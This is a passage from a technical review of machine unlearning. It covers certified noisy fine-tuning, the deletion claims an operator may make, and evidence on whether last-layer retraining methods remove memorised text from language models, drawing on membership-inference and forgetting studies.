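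They removed 10% of the user data in ten requests. Each request took two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, and was 16 to 25 times as fast. Before any deletion, the model was about as accurate as one with every layer fine-tuned, and more accurate than one with only a new output layer. Core data from the same field helped further. Treating 30% of a set of aircraft photographs as core data reduced both the test error and the remaining information, compared with using general images alone. The developer has to choose this design before training, and every prediction takes about twice the computation.

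### Fine-tuning with clipping and noise

If a network has already trained on the forget set in the ordinary way, a developer can still get a guarantee by changing all its weights. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, fine-tune on the retain set but add random noise and two kinds of clipping, which shrinks a vector if it is longer than a set limit:

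w₀ = clip(w, C₀)

w_(t+1) = w_t − η(clip(g_t, C₁) + λw_t) + noise,

where w holds the original weights, g_t is the gradient on a retained batch, η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The first clip limits how far apart the original and retrained models can be at the start. The second limits how much each step can drive them apart. The noise then hides the remaining difference. Without weight decay, T steps give the guarantee if the noise has variance

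σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T).

Strictly, the comparison is with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. The developer can then fine-tune normally on the retain set without weakening the guarantee.

On a small CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy steps and then recovered. It took 23 epochs to reach 50%, compared with 30 for retraining. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to information that survived the noise. But in one run they used a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 50, so each step halved every weight. After 30 steps, about a billionth of each original value was left, which makes the procedure close to a full reset.

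They also trained a new three-layer output section on a frozen, publicly pretrained ResNet-18 and unlearned only that section, using CF-3 with clipping and noise. Because the frozen layers were never trained on the forget set, the guarantee covers the whole model. On CIFAR-100, this method reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, while retraining the section from scratch (EU-3) took 34. EU-3 is exact in this setup, so the noisy method used 6% fewer epochs but gave a weaker guarantee. Differentially private training stayed below 20% accuracy.

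Larger networks lose more accuracy because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran the method on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

They also argue that a method with this kind of guarantee can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The number of noisy steps is fixed in advance, and the guarantee holds for every starting point, including random weights. If the original model is accurate after those steps, a model that starts from random weights must be nearly as accurate, so the same few steps would be enough to retrain from scratch.

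Dolgova and Stich assume that the original and retrained models start close together, and add noise to one block of weights at a time. After they removed a CIFAR-10 class, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the removal took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. The removal guarantee holds only if the assumed distance between the models is right. They estimate that distance from ten pairs of training runs, which is worthwhile only if many similar removal requests follow. Their method eventually changes every block, because permanently freezing some weights would require a separate argument that those weights contain no information from the forget set.

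### What an operator may claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each deletion method exact, certified or, if it has no guarantee, heuristic. Their labels apply to the methods above as follows.

| What the operator did | Permissible claim | Condition to state |
|---|---|---|
| Ran EU-k on frozen layers that never trained on the forget set | Exact | Covers only data used after pretraining |
| Subtracted the samples from a ridge regression on such layers | Exact, up to rounding | Also requires rechecking choices such as λ |
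| Applied a Newton step to a noisy output layer | Certified | Values of ε and δ, and deletions left before retraining |
| Did the same above differentially private layers | Certified | Combined ε, and number of records covered |
| Set all user weights to zero | Exact for all user data | Core data stays in the model |
| Removed part of the user data from those weights | Bounded remaining information | Size of the bound and amount of noise |
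| Fine-tuned every layer with clipping and noise | Certified | Values of ε and δ, and any assumed distance between models |
| Ran CF-k on any network, or EU-k on one that trained on the forget set throughout | Heuristic | No guarantee, whatever the test scores |

Output scores can't prove that a model has forgotten data, so an operator who claims exact deletion needs records that show which data trained each frozen layer and let an auditor repeat the calculation. Any stored features of individual images are also personal data, so the operator has to delete the requester's features too.

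## Does the approach carry over to language models?

A developer can continue training a language model on the retain set, but there is little evidence that this reliably removes chosen text, and the last layers look like the wrong ones to change. Direct tests of CF-k and EU-k on language models are scarce. Hayes and colleagues ran both only on image classifiers. *LUNE* (2025) compares unlearning methods on models with about seven billion weights and lists four that update only part of a network, but neither CF-k nor EU-k is among them. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from full fine-tuning, other methods applied to selected layers, and measurements of what models forget during ordinary training.

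### A retain set of trillions of tokens

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) with a stack of similar layers. Both methods could work as they do on an image classifier, but they would save much less time. Training an image classifier takes dozens of passes through the training set, and most of the time CF-k saved came from halving that number. A large language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only about once, so there are few passes to cut.

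The Allen Institute for AI, for example, pretrained its small open model OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula for computation per epoch, training only the last two layers of a 32-layer model takes about 38% of the computation for a full pass. One pass over the retain set would therefore take more than a third of the computation needed for retraining. Storing the frozen features wouldn't reduce this, because it saves computation only from the second pass onwards.

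A developer would have to use a small sample of the retained text instead. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider even that too compute-intensive for current language models, and note that more varied data tends to require a larger sample.

Sometimes the retain set isn't available, for instance to a company that adapts a model trained elsewhere. CF-k and EU-k then can't run, and methods that use only the forget set can lack the information needed to match retraining. Suppose a simple learner stores only the smallest number in a list. It stores 5 whether the list was 5, 7 and 9 or just 5 and 9. If someone deletes the 5, retraining gives 7 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the correct answer can't be determined from the stored 5 alone. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*,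 prove that simple threshold learners may need to retain as much information as the entire dataset to handle every deletion request.

Text generated by the model itself might replace the missing retain set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that such text works well for preventing unwanted forgetting, mostly in models with up to 46 million weights. The drawback for unlearning is that the model may also generate the text it is supposed to forget.

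### Facts that appear in many documents

A language model can still learn the facts in a deleted document from other documents that repeat them. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that when similar samples stay in the training data, a removed sample's influence persists even after retraining from scratch. CF-k and EU-k would also keep training on these similar samples, as they would on near-copies of a photograph.

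A language model can retain information from a removed text if other training texts state it in different words. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted invented biographies into the pretraining data of several models. Models trained only on paraphrases of the biographies could still supply personal details in response to new questions. When the biographies appeared many times, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger paraphrase model than against one trained on exact copies. If a developer removes one page about a person and keeps five others, the model will therefore probably still answer questions about that person. Full retraining without the removed page would have the same result, so the problem is the choice of forget set.

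### Fine-tuning PaLM 2 on the remaining data

Unlearning is a smaller task if the text to be removed was used only in fine-tuning. As with image classifiers, EU-k is then exact if fine-tuning changed only the last k layers, but not if it changed every layer.

Hayes and colleagues tested full fine-tuning in the second situation, using PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023. They first fine-tuned it for 15 epochs on 1,000 prompts with high-quality responses, from a collection called LIMA, plus 300 examples of their own:

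- 100 random strings of letters and digits
- 100 questions about private facts, such as a named person's salary, with answers
- 100 questions with false or harmful answers, one of which described the moon as a mix of cheddar cheese and cardboard

The model memorised all 300 and reproduced the expected response to each prompt. Hayes and colleagues then chose one of the three groups as the forget set and trained on the remaining data for 10 epochs.

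Their strong attack, U-LiRA, still detected the private facts and false answers with about 80% accuracy or more after every epoch. The simple attack was much less accurate and would have made the unlearning look successful. Random strings, by contrast, were hardest to detect after two epochs, but by the tenth the attack was as accurate on them as it had been before unlearning.

The random strings became detectable again because the model had forgotten them too thoroughly. Suppose models that never trained on a string have a loss of about 5 on it, while a model that has memorised it starts near zero. Unlearning raises that model's loss, and when it reaches 5, the attacker can't tell the model from the others. If the loss then climbs to 7, the string becomes detectable again because the model assigns it an unusually low probability.

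It is difficult to choose when to stop training because examples reach the right stopping point at different times. Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this with a related method, which directly raises the loss on the forget set. They dropped each random string from training once its loss reached the level of models not trained on it. Many of the losses kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. The attack's accuracy still exceeded 75%.

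The comparison may exaggerate how much the unlearned models retained. The attack compared them with models fine-tuned on LIMA alone, but a properly retrained model would also have trained on the other 200 inserted examples, and some of the attack's success could come from that difference. The attack was also built using only ten models of each kind.

Unlearning also saved little training here. A developer who kept the pretrained weights could repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set in 15 epochs, while an unlearning method that failed took 10.

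### Are the last layers the right ones to change?

The PaLM 2 experiment doesn't show what happens if most layers stay frozen. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, come closer to testing this, on LLaMA 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. They measured how strongly each layer ℓ responds to the forget set with

K_ℓ = average of ‖∇_ℓ L(x, y)‖₁ over the forget set,

where the term inside the average adds up the absolute slopes of the loss L for all the weights in the layer. This number rose sharply in the last two layers, which might seem to make them the obvious place to unlearn. Yet when they restricted updates to those two layers, the model unlearned poorly.

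A large slope shows that a small change to a weight would strongly affect the answer, but not that the weight stores the fact. The last layers turn features into a choice of words, so changes there affect the output directly, whatever the text. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is why the slopes there are large.

They also grouped neighbouring layers into blocks and compared which blocks to unlearn. Changing the blocks nearest the output hardly lowered accuracy on the forget set, and changing those nearest the input lowered it only slightly. Spreading the changes evenly worked a little better. Choosing the blocks with the largest slopes, but excluding any that contained the last two layers, worked best. With their standard settings, this method selects six of eight blocks, so it changes most of the network but leaves the last two layers alone. CF-k with a small k does nearly the opposite,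 since it changes only the last few layers.

This evidence counts against a small k, but it isn't a test of CF-k, because the training raised the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and the forget sets were collections of facts tested with multiple-choice questions. A larger k might also include the layers that matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* gives another reason to consider lower layers. In the Pythia models, changing a small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers, removed memorised text from the final model. Those weights had become influential early in pretraining.

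### What models forget during ordinary training

Language models do lose some memorised text as training continues, without any attempt to remove it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted sequences of random tokens into the training of a model with 110 million weights, then continued on ordinary web text. They measured how easily an attacker could pick out an inserted sequence from all the possible ones:

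exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the true one),

where the sequence with the lowest loss ranks first. Each additional point means the true sequence ranks twice as high. Exposure reached about 2 after insertion and fell to 1, the level of random guessing, within 10,000 steps. In a speech recognition model that had seen its inserted samples 20 times, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the same number of steps, and was still slightly above the guessing level after another 40,000.

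This is more forgetting than CF-k achieved in most of the later image experiments. A likely reason is that a language model still makes errors on text it was trained on only once, so further training keeps changing its weights, whereas the weights of a classifier that already fits its data change little. Training could also change all the layers, rather than only the last k.

Later experiments used larger models and more realistic text. When Wei and colleagues inserted sensitive text only in the first quarter of pretraining, they detected no memorisation by the end of training. Text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. They recommend placing sensitive data early, but describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model remembers.

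Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did find traces of training documents using a more sensitive measurement. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with a small share of the text replaced. They inserted one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 similar pairs and compared the result with the Allen Institute's original run. For new documents inserted once, the final model gave each token a probability about 2% higher, on average, than expected from the documents left out. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of training.

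A trace this small rarely identifies a single document. With an ideal comparison model, the main attack detected 3.8% of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Combining evidence from several documents worked better, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. With repetition, most individual documents also became detectable at the same false-alarm rate, somewhere between four and eight exposures.

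The later fine-tuning removed much less. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official sequence that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained. Smaller weight updates may partly explain this. Jagielski and colleagues found that an image classifier forgot samples much more slowly if it trained on them just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate rather than after it. A developer who runs CF-k on a finished model with a low learning rate may have the same problem, since small updates have to undo the effect of larger ones.

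Continued training on some of the old data is closer to unlearning. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares Comma, a language model trained on 2 trillion tokens, with a version trained on another 30 billion, a third of them from the original collection. The share of outputs that copied at least 50 tokens in a row from that collection fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. Some of the copied text may have been in the new mixture, so copying would probably fall further for text that a developer leaves out entirely.

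Familiar content is also harder to forget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B forgot examples less when the base model already predicted them well. *Forgetting in Language Models* attributes forgetting to drift away from the pretraining data, and reports that training on such data greatly reduces it. This creates a conflict for CF-k, because training on retained text protects the model's abilities but can also protect whatever the forget set has in common with that text.

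### The order of training stages

Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining on web text, then instruction following, then safety training. This complicates the choice of a retain set. If the unwanted document was in the pretraining data, the retain set includes data from every stage, and resuming training on web text alone could erode what the model learnt in later stages.

It also complicates the comparison with retraining. Yu and colleagues study methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on that set. They take two linear models trained on the same data in different orders, with weights that differ by Δ₀. After t steps of gradient ascent, the difference is

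Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where M depends on the learning rate and the forgotten inputs. If M amounts to 0.1 in some direction, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 in 50 steps. The predictions move apart as well, so after enough steps at most one of the two models can match a given retrained model.

Similar differences appeared in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Each model went through the same four fine-tuning stages, with the safety examples in a different position each time, and then unlearned those examples. The table shows how far the average log probability of the safe responses fell in Llama 3.1 8B. NPO is similar to gradient ascent but gentler.

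| Position of the safety stage | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 |

In nearly all tests, unlearning was slowest when it came directly after the model had learnt the examples. The order of training also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a separate test of six orders, unlearning one phrasing of a response suppressed an equivalent phrasing in only two.

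Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, so their proof doesn't apply to CF-k or EU-k. But in a linear model, training on the retain set leaves the weights unchanged in directions orthogonal to every retained sample, so the order of training can still affect the result. EU-k removes the effects of that order from the layers it resets, but not from the frozen ones.

### Forgotten text can return

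Fine-tuning a language model after unlearning can bring forgotten text back, even if the new data is harmless and doesn't contain that text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, observed this with three unlearning methods and found that similar sentence structure between the new data and the forgotten text mattered more than a shared topic. Testing a model straight after unlearning can therefore miss text that later training would bring back.

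*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) gives reason for concern about methods that leave most weights unchanged, though it didn't test CF-k or EU-k. It describes a method that edits only a few middle layers. The method suppresses the forget set well at first, but much of the content comes back, which the paper attributes to the many untouched weights. Yoon and colleagues reduced this problem by paraphrasing the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning it. CF-k and EU-k can't use this remedy because they never train on the forget set.
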